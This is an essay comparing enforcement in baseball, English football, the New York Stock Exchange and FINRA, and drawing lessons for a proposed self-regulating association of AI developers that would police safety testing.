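Major League Baseball punished individual executives in its case against the Houston Astros. In November 2019, former Astros pitcher Mike Fiers told *The Athletic* that the team had cheated in 2017, the year it won its first World Series. Players had watched a live camera feed of the opposing catcher's hand signals, worked out which pitch was coming, and banged on a trash can to tell the batter. Teams may read these signals by eye but not with electronic equipment.

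On 13 January 2020, two months after the article, Commissioner Rob Manfred fined the Astros $5 million, the maximum under baseball's constitution. He also took away their first- and second-round draft picks for two years and suspended the general manager, Jeff Luhnow, and the field manager, A.J. Hinch, without pay until after the 2020 World Series, according to YES Network's *MLB reveals punishments for Houston Astros*. The owner, Jim Crane, dismissed both men the same day and described this as "going above and beyond" the league's penalty, according to WGBH (2020).

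The $5 million fine alone would have deterred almost no one. CBS Sports' *Astros cheating scandal* reports that the league had apparently raised its cap from $2 million to $5 million a few years earlier, but still calls the sum insignificant for a club. It adds that a World Series win brings in money from merchandise, advertising and new fans for years. The Astros kept the title and that money. Even an owner certain of being caught might have thought a championship well worth $5 million.

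Losing draft picks was worse for the club. A pick is the right to sign a promising young player before other teams can, and it has value only because the clubs have agreed to respect it, so the league can cancel one without collecting any money. The other clubs each move up a place in the order, so they gain slightly from the punishment instead of having to pay for it. The Houston Astros' *Astros Statement Regarding Today's Ruling by MLB* confirms that Manfred had also used picks as compensation in 2017, when he gave the Astros two of the St. Louis Cardinals' highest available picks after a Cardinals employee broke into the Astros' database.

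Manfred was less successful at punishing everyone responsible. Investigators interviewed 68 witnesses, including 23 current or former Astros players, according to WikiLeague's archive page on the decision, *Statement of the Commissioner* (2020). The league offered players immunity in return for their testimony, so Manfred punished none of them, even though he concluded that players had driven the trash-can scheme. He also found no evidence that Crane had known about it.

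Nolan's *If You Can't Pay the Fines, Don't [Digitally] Steal the Signs* suggests less flattering reasons for both decisions. The players' union would probably have fought any suspensions, and difficult contract talks were about to begin. The commissioner also owes his job to Crane and the 29 other owners. The immunity is easier to defend than the article implies. A private investigator cannot force people to talk, so an AI association investigating a skipped test would probably also have to offer the engineers who skipped it immunity in exchange for their testimony.

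Manfred had also warned every club in September 2017, when he fined the Boston Red Sox for a similar offense and said that the next offender might lose draft picks. The Astros kept cheating into that autumn's postseason. They may have doubted that he would find out, or that he would follow through on the threat. He did follow through, but he found out only because a former player talked to reporters.

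### Everton, Forest and Manchester City

English football's Premier League limits how much money a club may lose over three years. The league's board investigates suspected breaches. An independent commission decides both guilt and punishment, and its members come from a panel whose chair is independent of the league (Figueiredo, *Setting Sail*, 2026). Either side can appeal to a three-member board within 14 days. After that, a club can go to arbitration only on narrow grounds, such as bad faith or a decision that no reasonable panel could have reached.

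Three cases from the 2023–24 season produced points deductions:

| Case | Loss above the limit | Final deduction | Excess loss per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everton, first case | £19.5 million | 6 points (10 before appeal) | £3.3 million |
| Nottingham Forest | £34.5 million | 4 points | £8.6 million |
| Everton, second case | £16.6 million | 2 points | £8.3 million |

A win is worth three points, and the bottom three clubs drop into a lower division, where they earn much less. In the first Everton case, the appeal board held that fines, transfer bans and suspended points deductions were not enough for a breach of the loss limit. A points deduction sets a club back equally in the table however rich its owner is, while a fine matters less to a richer owner.

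The differences in the last column come partly from conduct after the breach. Forest had admitted its breach, and the commission deducted four points instead of the eight the league wanted. Everton's second penalty was reduced because it admitted the breach early and had already lost points for some of the same seasons. Reducing a penalty for an admission makes sense because the admission avoids a long hearing. The commission decided Forest's case about two months after the charge.

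The case against Manchester City has taken nearly eight years so far. The league began investigating in December 2018, shortly after the press published emails that the Portuguese whistleblower Rui Pinto had obtained. It charged the club in February 2023. The hearing ran from 16 September to 6 December 2024, and the commission took another 21 months to reach a verdict.

*Manchester City appeal expected in December* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the commission upheld all but one of the 115 charges. According to the league's summary, City used sham contracts to inflate its revenues and reduce its costs by more than £900 million over nine seasons, and hid this from its auditors. Money that appeared to come from sponsors had come from the company that owned the club. City denies wrongdoing and has appealed.

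The Premier League has yet to punish Manchester City. According to the league's *Independent Commission's full decision on Manchester City* (2026), published on 6 December, an appeal board will hear the case soon and should rule in the new year. The commission will consider sanctions later, at a separate private hearing. If City loses the appeal, it can still appeal the punishment, so the case could continue beyond the end of the season in May.

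City caused some of the delay. The commission found that the club had "made concerted efforts to stop and frustrate" the investigation, the Premier League reported in September. But the more important difference from the other cases was the evidence. Everton and Forest submitted accounts from which the league could calculate a breach, while City, according to the commission, submitted false ones. A system that relies on members' own figures can punish a truthful member in months but take years to punish one that lies, which weakens the incentive to be truthful. An AI association that relied on developers' own test reports would have the same weakness.

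Delay also makes a penalty a weaker deterrent. If a club discounts future losses at 10 percent a year, a penalty imposed in 2027 for a breach in 2010 must be about five times as large as an immediate one to deter the club equally. City won five league titles between the start of the investigation and the hearing. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the model in question many times.

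Nobody knows what the punishment will be, since the rules allow anything from a fine to expulsion. Figueiredo calculates that at Everton's rate of six points for £19.5 million, City would lose about 277 points, more than a club can win in two seasons. The comparison is loose, because Everton's figure is the excess over a limit and City's is the whole amount by which it misstated its finances. Still, the commission can hardly punish £900 million of deception more lightly than Everton's overspending, and the heaviest penalties would remove one of the league's most popular teams.

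That conflict is a good reason to have outsiders choose the penalty. League executives would have to consider television revenue, and the other clubs have their own interests. Brown (2026), in *Manchester City charge leak raises prospect of years of appeals*, raises the possibility that rival clubs will claim compensation from City.

### Twelve clubs that tried to leave

On 18 April 2021, City and eleven other clubs tried to leave together by announcing a European Super League to replace the Champions League, the main competition run by European football's governing body, UEFA. The others were Arsenal, Chelsea, Liverpool, Manchester United and Tottenham from England; Atlético Madrid, Barcelona and Real Madrid from Spain; and Inter, Juventus and AC Milan from Italy. The founders would have kept their places regardless of their results.

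The twelve famous clubs' threat to leave was real because they could play each other, whereas a single club would have had nobody to play. But they weakened the threat by planning to stay in their national leagues, which still provided much of their income. UEFA and the leagues threatened to ban them from domestic competitions and to bar their players from national teams. Fans protested outside stadiums, some of the clubs' own players and managers objected, and the British government threatened to legislate.

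All six English clubs withdrew within about two days, and Atlético, Inter and Milan followed. It is hard to say how much the threatened sanctions contributed, since nobody imposed them and the fans' opposition alone might have made the clubs withdraw.

The settlements afterwards are more instructive. The six English clubs together paid £22 million, a small sum for them, but each also agreed to a £25 million fine and a 30-point deduction if it tried again. The nine clubs that had withdrawn made a similar promise to UEFA, agreeing to a fine of €100 million each if they joined an unauthorized competition. The clubs accepted these higher penalties for leaving after their first attempt had failed, when they were in no position to bargain. An AI association would do better to ask for such a promise when a company joins, while the company still expects to keep it.

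The Super League's backers also sued. On 21 December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that FIFA, the world governing body, and UEFA could not leave it to their own discretion whether to approve new competitions and punish clubs that went ahead without approval. The criteria for approval and the sanctions had to be transparent, objective, non-discriminatory and proportionate. The court did not rule that the Super League itself had to be approved.

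The judgment protects members from a dominant body that both runs an industry's main competition and decides who may compete with it. The Standards Authority would be in a similar position if companies needed its certificate to do business in Europe, because its three founders would be setting the conditions for their own competitors. It would then need published criteria for refusing or withdrawing a certificate. This law is less likely to restrict a voluntary body that nobody depends on.

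### What an AI developer can do alone

League discipline works because a club can't run its business without opponents, a schedule and a competition that people care about. Even the last-placed Premier League club received more than £100 million in shared league payments in 2023–24. Membership accounts for nearly all of a club's value, so a league can impose a very large sanction before leaving becomes the better option for the club. Leagues fall short mainly in detecting breaches and punishing them promptly.

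An AI developer does not need opponents as a football club does, so it could leave an association and go on selling its models. Its rivals also have less reason to care whether it survives, because they gain customers if it goes bankrupt. Football clubs have fewer matches to sell when their competitors go bankrupt, which gives them a reason to keep a guilty club in the league. AI developers might have no similar reason to keep a guilty member in their association.

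The comparison has some value because AI developers do depend on each other in some ways. A serious accident at one company could bring restrictions on all of them, much as Sterling's remarks threatened every owner's income. Some also rent computing power from competitors, as Anthropic does from Google. A supplier that cut off a customer for breaking a safety norm would hurt it as badly as any league hurts a club. But if competitors agreed to cut off a customer, US antitrust law might treat the agreement as an illegal group boycott.

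An AI association also cannot assume that courts would be as lenient with it as they have been with baseball. In Finley's case, the judges wrote that baseball "cannot be analogized to any other business", and they relied heavily on the history of the commissioner's office. *Molinas* is a more useful precedent because the court applied ordinary antitrust law and upheld a rule that the league plainly needed. A rule against releasing untested models might pass the same test if the association could show that it applied the rule evenly.

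The penalties that hurt clubs most took away points, draft picks and places in the competition, all of which the leagues had created. An AI association has nothing like these at first, but it could create some, such as early warnings about attacks, shared tests that would be expensive for one member to build alone, or a certificate that large customers insist on.

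## The New York Stock Exchange

Stockbrokers depend on one another because a broker with shares to sell needs somebody to buy them. The New York Stock Exchange used that dependence to discipline its members for decades before federal regulation began in 1934. It was a private club with its own rules and judges and a trading floor closed to non-members. Its predecessor was already settling disputes between brokers in the 1820s. Until 1858, New York's courts would not enforce most contracts to deliver stock at a later date, so brokers had little choice but to settle such disputes among themselves.

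The exchange also set rules for the companies it listed. It enforced one of the best known for about sixty years, then stopped when General Motors broke it.

### What an expelled member lost

In 1869 the exchange gave all its powers to a committee of 42 members, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. The committee wrote the rules, judged members accused of breaking them, and could fine, suspend or expel offenders. By the time Congress investigated Wall Street in 1912, the exchange had about 1,100 members, and a newcomer normally had to buy a seat from one of them.

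A seat cost as little as $500 in the 1860s, $80,000 in 1901 and $600,000 in 1929. *The work of the Stock Exchange* explains that the price roughly reflected a seat's expected future earnings. The seat price looks like a market price for V, the membership value.

But an expelled member kept most of his seat's value. The exchange once expelled a member named Hutchinson and confiscated his seat. The courts upheld the expulsion but ruled that the seat was his property. In 1927 the exchange expelled Herman Booth, who had failed to produce his books and turned out not to keep any. His seat, which he had bought in 1914 for at most $55,000, sold for a record $235,000. TIME's *Exchange Ouster* put his profit at $180,000 or more.

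An expelled broker therefore lost his reputation and whatever he could have earned beyond the price of the seat. If his seat was worth $900,000 to him and seats were selling for $600,000, he lost $300,000. The exchange could use the sale money to pay an expelled member's debts to other members, so the seat protected members better than it protected the public. An AI association that takes deposits from its members should state in the contract that a member forfeits its deposit for breaking a safety rule, not only for failing to pay its dues.

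The exchange expelled fewer than twenty members in the seven years to 1927. There is good evidence that it rarely looked for misconduct, so the low number doesn't show that brokers were honest. In 1909 a New York State commission recommended regular inspections of members' books, but the exchange only authorized a committee to examine a member's dealings. Its lawyers, Milburn and Taylor, explained in *Brief on Behalf of the New York Stock Exchange* that it went no further because members strongly opposed "such inquisitorial scrutiny".

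The New York Stock Exchange had unusually broad rules. A member could lose his seat for "conduct inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade", which covered behavior that was unfair but legal. According to the exchange's counsel, a court would uphold an expulsion if the exchange had charged the member with a specific violation, given him a hearing, relied on some evidence and acted in good faith. The Supreme Court later considered the exchange's procedures under antitrust law in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange*. Congress valued the flexibility of the exchange's rules enough to leave it alone after investigating it in 1912, even though the investigators had found that officials knew of market manipulation and did nothing.

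The most common manipulation of the 1920s was the stock pool. A few traders quietly bought a stock, sold it back and forth among themselves to raise the price, and then sold it to the investors who had followed them in. The exchange's president said there was little he could do about pools. The SEC Historical Society agrees that he could do little, since the traders and specialists who dominated the governing committee regarded pools as part of the business. The exchange refused to outlaw pools even when President Hoover asked it to.

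In the same decade, the Exchange expelled Edwin Stern for making $1,000 on a complicated deal in the shares of a shirt company. Members had an interest in punishing a man who cheated on the floor, because they might be his next victims, but much less interest in stopping a practice that cost outsiders money. An AI association may likewise find it much easier to punish a member for stealing another's secrets than for skipping a safety test.

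### Who knew about Richard Whitney

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1934 to oversee the exchanges, but left them to discipline their own members. Four years later, the New York exchange discovered thefts by Richard Whitney, who had been its president five times.

Whitney had taken a customer's securities as early as 1926, and from 1930 he did it regularly. According to the SEC's *Report on Investigation* (1938), his brokerage firm had been insolvent for at least three and a half years when it failed in March 1938. The exchange took no action against him in that time.

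Some people had known for months. In November 1937 the exchange demanded that Whitney hand over cash and securities belonging to its Gratuity Fund, which supported the families of dead members. Whitney told his brother George that he had been using customers' securities. George, a partner in the bank J. P. Morgan & Co., borrowed $1,082,000 from another partner, Thomas Lamont, so that Richard could repay the fund. According to TIME, George testified that he told Lamont his brother was "in a jam" and explained "the general terms".

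Neither partner told the exchange what he knew. Whitney borrowed another $27.4 million from banks, brokers, friends and relatives in the four months from November, and still owed $3.3 million of it when his firm failed. A warning in November would probably have saved some of those lenders from losses.

The SEC blamed an "unwritten code of silence" about members' misconduct, in conclusions that TIME's *Code of Silence* quotes at length. J. P. Morgan testified that he would not have reported Whitney either. His bank replied that George had done what any brother would do, and that nobody could have concealed the affair from the exchange, since its own officer had demanded and received the property. The second argument has some force, because an official who has to insist on the return of a million dollars has good reason to ask where it went.

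Family loyalty explains George's silence better than Lamont's. Business ties may have mattered too, because Whitney's firm had once handled about 30 percent of the bank's bond orders. Some AI developers have similar ties. A company that rents computing power to a competitor, or owns part of that competitor, may be among the first to learn that it has broken a safety rule, and would lose money by reporting it.

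The exchange finally caught Whitney through a financial reporting requirement. It had long required financial statements from firms that dealt with the public, and late in 1937 it extended the requirement to firms like Whitney's, which dealt with brokers and banks. Whitney asked for more time. According to TIME's *Ex-Knight*, his request made the exchange curious, and when his report arrived it sent an accountant to check the figures. TIME also reported that a false rumor that the firm was selling Greyhound shares in distress had helped prompt the inquiry. The investigation showed that the firm was insolvent.

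The exchange then acted quickly, bringing charges on 7 March 1938, suspending the firm the next day and expelling Whitney on 17 March. It also suspended two of his partners for three years. Whitney pleaded guilty to grand larceny and went to Sing Sing prison. The case shows that the exchange could expel a former president who was already bankrupt, but not whether it would have expelled a solvent one.

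Within hours of the expulsion, it adopted a new constitution with a smaller board, a professional staff and a full-time paid president, William McChesney Martin. That autumn it announced further reforms:

- more frequent financial reports, annual independent audits and surprise inspections;
- a limit on a broker's debts of 15 times his working capital, down from 20;
- a ban on buying securities with borrowed money by firms that dealt with the public;
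- a duty to report any substantial loan that good collateral did not fully secure.

The last rule would have required Whitney and his lenders to disclose much of what they had kept quiet. Together the reforms made theft easier to detect, even if no colleague chose to report it.

They did less to change how the exchange judged powerful people. In November 1938 the SEC sent the exchange the evidence about people who had known of Whitney's conduct and asked it to consider whether they had broken exchange rules. On 14 December, 29 members of the board discussed this for at least two hours and voted, with one dissent, to do nothing.

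Martin and a board member, Paul Shields, explained the vote to the SEC's chairman, William O. Douglas, two days later. According to the SEC's *Memorandum of Conference* (1938), about ten board members saw no guilt and wished the insiders had succeeded in hushing the matter up. The others thought there probably was some guilt but that the publicity had been punishment enough. They also feared that a censure would discredit the exchange more than inaction would, the concern about embarrassment that Lima and Núñez modeled. The dissenter, Robert Hutchins, was the president of the University of Chicago and represented the public on the board. He wanted to suspend those involved.

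The board had a procedural excuse, since it had only the SEC's transcript to go on, and according to Shields the transcript did not show guilt on its face. It could have held its own hearing, but it rejected that idea because it expected the hearing to clear everyone.

Martin said that the exchange would not have applied its rules to these people, however it had worded them. Both men agreed that it would have acted promptly and vigorously against an uninfluential member, and Shields had no doubt that it would have punished him if he had been in Lamont's place. They hoped the SEC would find a way to take over such cases.

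This account comes from Douglas and an aide, and Douglas had an interest in showing that the exchange needed supervision. But Martin and Shields had little reason to exaggerate their own institution's failure when speaking to a regulator. If they were right, p, the chance of punishment, was high for a small broker and close to zero for a Morgan partner. An AI association that enforced its rules this way would deter its smaller members but not the companies with the most capable models. One independent director would not be enough to prevent that, since Hutchins lost by a wide margin.

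### General Motors and the one-vote rule

The exchange has since handed most of the day-to-day discipline of brokers to FINRA. It had a different kind of power over listed companies, which were not members. It could delist them, which means removing their shares from trading on the exchange.

One of the New York Stock Exchange's listing rules gave every common share one vote. The rule grew out of a scandal over the exchange's 1925 listing of the carmaker Dodge Brothers. The public had bought $130 million of Dodge's bonds, preferred stock and nonvoting common shares, but an investment bank controlled the company through voting shares it had bought for $2.25 million. The exchange began to look critically at such arrangements in 1926 and banned nonvoting common stock outright in 1940 (Bainbridge 1991, *The Short Life and Resurrection of SEC Rule 19C-4*).

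For decades few companies challenged the policy. A New York listing made shares easier to sell, probably lowered the cost of raising money, and carried prestige. One survey found only thirty companies on American markets between 1940 and 1978 that had common shares with unequal or no voting rights.

Hostile takeovers made shares with unequal voting rights attractive again in the early 1980s. If managers hold shares with ten votes each and everyone else's shares have one, the managers can outvote all the other owners with a little over 9 percent of the shares, and a bidder who buys the rest cannot remove them.

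General Motors had another reason to break the rule. In 1984 it bought the computer services company Electronic Data Systems for $2.5 billion and planned to pay partly with a new class of stock that carried half a vote per share. The exchange suspended enforcement of the rule and set up a committee to study it.

To see why, let L be the value to General Motors of its New York listing and A the value of a listing on the next-best market. The company would lose only L − A by delisting, so that difference is the V of the earlier sections. A had risen, though the New York exchange had done nothing to make its own listing worse. NASDAQ, a computer network that connected dealers, had made trading outside the exchanges much easier, and it had no rule on voting rights. The American Stock Exchange had a rule, but it was weaker than New York's. Bainbridge cites a study that found that, once NASDAQ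 existed, a New York listing no longer brought a statistically significant gain in share price. That finding is an average, and a company as large as General Motors may have valued its listing more.

If the exchange had delisted General Motors, it would have lost one of the country's best-known companies and the trading in its shares, a loss that is hard to estimate in dollars. More than 29 listed companies had created unequal shares by December 1986, the exchange's chairman, John Phelan, testified in the SEC's *New York Stock Exchange's Proposal Amending "One Share, One Vote" Rule* (1986). The exchange would have had to delist the others too, or explain why not.

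Phelan had told Congress in May 1985 that if managers and shareholders had to choose between staying on the exchange, exposed to takeover, and taking steps that might get them delisted, there was "a good chance" they would risk delisting. He still believed in the rule but doubted that the exchange could keep it alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Board May End Its Rule of 1 Share, 1 Vote* (1985). The head of the American Stock Exchange warned of a "race to the bottom", although his own exchange already allowed shares with unequal voting rights.

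In June 1985 the markets tried to solve the problem by all adopting the same rule, but they failed. In September 1986 the New York exchange asked the SEC to let it relax its own rule instead. *Proposed Rules Changes* (Buck, 1986), the exchange's submission, would let a public company create unequal shares with the approval of a majority of its independent directors and of holders of a majority of the votes outside management's control. The exchange had surveyed more than 3,200 of its constituents. Only 13 percent replied, but those who did strongly favored a change.

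Giving up the rule may not have hurt investors much. The Department of Justice (1986) supported the proposal, arguing that companies should be free to choose their own structure and that the available studies found no harm to shareholders' wealth. It conceded in a footnote that insiders had owned much of the stock in the companies studied, which could have hidden some harm. Companies may leave an association to avoid a rule that is useless or one that works, and the association cannot tell which from their departure alone.

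Another attempt at a voluntary agreement collapsed in 1987, reportedly because the American Stock Exchange resisted. In July 1988 the SEC imposed a common rule, Rule 19c-4, which barred the main exchanges and NASDAQ from listing a company that took away or reduced its existing shareholders' voting rights. The rule was narrower than one share, one vote, because a company could still sell new shares with fewer votes as long as existing shareholders kept their voting rights. In the notation above, the SEC was trying to lower A by making a company that broke the rule lose access to every major American market at once.

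The rule lasted less than two years. The Business Roundtable, an association of large companies' chief executives, sued, and in June 1990 a federal appeals court struck it down. *The Business Roundtable, Petitioner, v. Securities and Exchange Commission, Respondent* (Williams, 1990) held that Congress had given the SEC power over what companies must tell shareholders before a vote, but had left the distribution of voting power to state law. The judges took no position on whether the rule was wise. The same limit would apply to AI. Companies could escape an association's rules by leaving it, and a government agency can prevent that only if the law gives it authority over the conduct in question.

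Bainbridge reports that by 1991, despite the judgment, two of the main markets had adopted standards similar to the rule. The New York Stock Exchange's *NYSE Voting Rights Interpretations Under LCM Section 313* still bars companies from disparately reducing existing shareholders' votes. The markets may have found it easier to keep a rule they were already applying than to agree on a new one. If so, even a temporary legal requirement might help competing AI developers settle on a common standard.

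### The companies exchanges do remove

Exchanges do delist companies, though mostly small ones or those that file their accounts late. Many delistings involve no misconduct. A company can lose its listing because too few people own its shares, and others leave by choice or after a merger. A count of delistings would therefore greatly overstate how often exchanges punish companies.

These removals are easier for an exchange than delisting General Motors would have been. A missed deadline or a shortage of shareholders is a matter of fact, so the exchange does not have to find anyone guilty of misconduct. A small company also brings in little business, and may not find another major market willing to list it.

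An AI association could copy the exchange's simple triggers by automatically suspending a member's safety certificate when a test report is late, without waiting for competitors to decide whether the member deserves it. That would help only if nobody could waive the rule for an important member. The New York exchange made an exception for Ford in 1956, long before NASDAQ existed, by listing the company even though its shares had unequal voting rights.

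## FINRA and the securities industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want to copy FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private non-profit corporation funded by the firms it regulates. Unlike the leagues and the old exchange, it has a federal law requiring firms to belong.

### Why a broker can't walk out

In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let brokers who traded outside the exchanges form associations under SEC supervision. They formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. Membership was voluntary, but the act let the NASD bar its members from giving outside firms the discounts they gave each other. Outside firms therefore had to pay members the same price as the public, which made it hard to profit from reselling. Joining a self-regulatory organization did not become generally compulsory until 1983 (Washington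 Examiner, *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, 2026). In 2007 the NASD merged with the New York Stock Exchange's regulatory arm to become FINRA.

Congress therefore gave FINRA membership its value, V, which a voluntary association has to build for itself. An expelled broker loses nearly all of its brokerage business, so FINRA can impose a very large sanction before a member would rather leave. However, a firm that gives advice for a fee but does not trade for customers can register with the SEC or a state instead, so a broker in trouble can sometimes change businesses without leaving finance.

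Members pay FINRA fees that depend mainly on their revenue, their trading and the number of people they register. According to Thomas, the board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors to offset the influence of the industry's money. An independent governor cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member.

### From an examination to a federal court

FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 registered persons. Its staff examine firms and monitor trading, and they refer suspected violations to a separate Enforcement Department. Rule 8210 requires members and their employees to hand over documents and testify. FINRA can bar a person who refuses, whereas a member of a voluntary association could refuse and resign.

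Before bringing charges, the enforcement staff normally tell the firm what they intend to allege and give it 30 days to respond. The case then usually ends in a settlement. An office within FINRA, independent of the enforcement lawyers, must approve each settlement and authorize each formal complaint. A firm that contests a complaint goes before a panel made up of a FINRA hearing officer and, usually, two people from the industry. The firm can appeal the panel's decision to the National Adjudicatory Council, which has 15 members, most of them from outside the industry. FINRA's board can also choose to review a case. The firm can then appeal to the SEC, and after that to a federal appeals court.

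Eckert and Paredes (2026), in *Recommendations Based on Review of FINRA Enforcement Program*, found that firms settle the overwhelming majority of their disciplinary cases, and that practical constraints can keep a firm from contesting a case long enough to reach a judge. A firm with a decent defense may prefer a modest fine to years of hearings. Some settlements will therefore punish firms that did little wrong, while others will let guilty firms off lightly, and outsiders will find it hard to tell them apart.

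### What the penalties amount to

*Who Watches the Watchers?* (Frank-Holzner, 2025) reports that FINRA permanently barred 227 individuals and suspended 328 in 2022. FINRA also imposed $54.5 million in fines, ordered $26.2 million in restitution, and referred 663 cases for prosecution. Relative to its current membership, it barred roughly one person for every 2,800 registered and imposed about $17,000 in fines per firm. Whether these rates are adequate depends on how common misconduct is among brokers, which has to be measured independently.

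FINRA does punish well-known firms. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, the largest fine FINRA had ever imposed, and ordered about $12.6 million in restitution. The fine was about 6 percent of Robinhood's 2020 revenue, which is painful but far less than the value of being allowed to trade.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, thinks the fines are generally too low. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, quotes Bennett as saying that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine "than devote the resources necessary to meet their compliance obligations". If Bennett is right, FINRA's problem differs from a voluntary body's, because FINRA can set S very high but sets it far below that limit.

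Kahn also reports that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year after it gained the authority to apply that label to high-risk firms. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigators, found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, based on public records of customer complaints, regulatory trouble and brokers hired from expelled firms. Zero is a low number even if some of the 13 avoided the label legitimately, since the rule lets a firm do so by shedding staff.

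Politicians criticize FINRA as both too powerful and too timid. Subcommittee chair Ann Wagner made both complaints at a congressional hearing in December 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Bipartisan lawmakers bash Finra* (2023). At the same hearing, FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook (2023), said self-regulation can adapt to fast-changing markets. Both complaints can be true, since a regulator can overburden a small firm with document requests and still fine a large one too little.

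### The outside review of 2026

In July 2025 FINRA asked Paul Eckert, a law professor, and Troy Paredes, a former SEC commissioner, to review its enforcement program. They held dozens of meetings with staff, member firms, state regulators, investor advocates and defense lawyers, and published 24 recommendations on 30 June 2026. They did no audit, analyzed no data on past cases, and took no position on whether FINRA should punish more or less. Their review did not cover examinations or hearings. It is a good guide to how people experience FINRA's enforcement process, but it can't show how many violations FINRA misses.

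Many of the recommendations would help accused firms:

- FINRA should adopt time limits for bringing cases, with five years as one reasonable default. Eckert and Paredes cite a New York Stock Exchange case that began about fourteen years after the first misconduct.
- A neutral official should hear a firm's objection to an unusually burdensome demand for documents.
- Firms should be able to earn credit for cooperation that is less than "extraordinary", the current standard.
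- FINRA should stop adding a charge of unethical conduct to technical violations that involve nothing unethical.

The Hedge Fund Law Report's *FINRA Report Urges Stronger Due Process and Transparency* concluded that some of the proposals would shift the process significantly in favor of accused firms. That may be fair, but it could also make discipline slower and milder. The proposed time limits would allow exceptions, which would matter in a case like Manchester City's, where the accused spent years hiding the evidence.

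In many FINRA cases, the investigative file consists entirely of documents from the accused firm. FINRA can rely on them because it can bar people from the industry if they lie or refuse to answer, and because it can check their answers against trading data. A private AI association would have the developer's documents but would lack both that power and comparable data.

The other concerns who decides. Formally, the National Adjudicatory Council approves settlements, but it has for years delegated this to FINRA's staff. Eckert and Paredes suggest reconsidering that delegation, and they want the chief executive more involved in individual cases before they end. That could make penalties more consistent, but the chief executive also has to keep the largest members content, and William McChesney Martin's account of the Whitney affair shows that someone in that position may be willing to overlook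 misconduct.

### The dealers who avoided odd eighths

Compulsory membership stops a firm from escaping punishment, but it doesn't make an association look for violations by the members who run it. The NASD badly neglected that work in the early 1990s, when it owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded there.

Nasdaq dealers quoted one price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it, and they earned the difference, called the spread. They quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz published a study of dealers' quotes in 1991 for 100 of the most actively traded Nasdaq stocks. For 70 of them, dealers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛ or $20⅜. Quotes for comparable stocks on the New York and American exchanges used every eighth. If nobody quotes an odd eighth, the spread can't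 fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares at the quoted prices would lose at least $250 to the spread, compared with $125 if the spread were one eighth.

Christie and Schultz could not rule out tacit collusion. Other economists replied that prices bunch on round numbers in many markets where nobody colludes. Newspapers reported the study on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began using odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half, as Christie and Schultz showed in a second paper with Jeffrey Harris. Dealers in Intel and Apple followed on the next trading day. The timing made the innocent explanation harder to believe, because a habit of rounding would be unlikely to end just as newspapers reported it.

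In August 1996 an SEC report on the affair found that many dealers had followed a pricing convention and had harassed or refused to trade with dealers who broke it. It also found that dealers had too much influence over the NASD, which had failed for years to deal with this conduct adequately while pursuing small firms whose quick trades through an automated system cost the dealers money. The NASD neither admitted nor denied the findings, but agreed to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement.

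Nasdaq dealers were good at disciplining each other, but the rule they enforced cheated their customers by keeping spreads wide. Everyone could see a dealer's quotes on a screen, so detecting a breach took seconds, and a dealer needed the others to trade with him. The same conditions kept diamond dealers honest. The official system lacked these advantages, because the people harmed were investors, who mostly didn't know they were overpaying.

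Thomas argues that members of an AI body would want it to enforce the rules because each would like its rivals scrutinized. The Nasdaq case and the stock pools of the 1920s suggest a limit to this argument, because rivals have little reason to report a shortcut that profits them all. If every frontier developer found the same safety test slow and expensive, they might all keep quiet when others skipped it.

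### Brokers who found new jobs

FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories in a free online database called BrokerCheck. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, uses it to follow about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015. About 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, which the paper defines to include regulatory sanctions, customer complaints that ended in a payment, and dismissals over alleged wrongdoing. At some large firms, more than 15 percent had such a record.

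About 48 percent of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Almost three quarters of advisers with new misconduct therefore remained in the industry. Past offenders were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

Some of these records are less damning than they look, since a firm may settle a weak complaint because a lawsuit would cost more, so the 7 percent figure is rough. But such settlements do not easily explain why offenders repeat so often, or why the firms that hired them tended to have more past misconduct already. By hiring offenders, careless firms canceled part of the sanction that careful firms were imposing.

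These numbers also give context for the 227 people FINRA barred in 2022. FINRA rarely removes an adviser for anything short of the worst misconduct, and relies on employers and customers to read the record and react, which they do only partly. An association that published AI developers' violations and relied on customers to react might get a similarly limited response, although its members' customers include large companies and governments, which have the resources to read the reports.

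### Expelling Alpine Securities

Expulsion, FINRA's strongest sanction, is under legal challenge. Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah, had raised an account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. In 2022 a FINRA hearing panel ordered the firm expelled for this and other treatment of its customers, and ordered it to stop that conduct. Alpine appealed within FINRA, which put the expulsion on hold. In 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of more than 35,000 violations of the order to stop, and began an expedited proceeding that could have expelled the firm at once, before the SEC had considered the case.

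Alpine sued, arguing among other things that a private body may not hold such power. In November 2024, in *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for Alpine to seek review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, so the court said only that Alpine would probably win on this point. It let the expedited proceeding continue, though Judge Justin Walker, dissenting in part, would have stopped that too. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025, which left the ruling in place.

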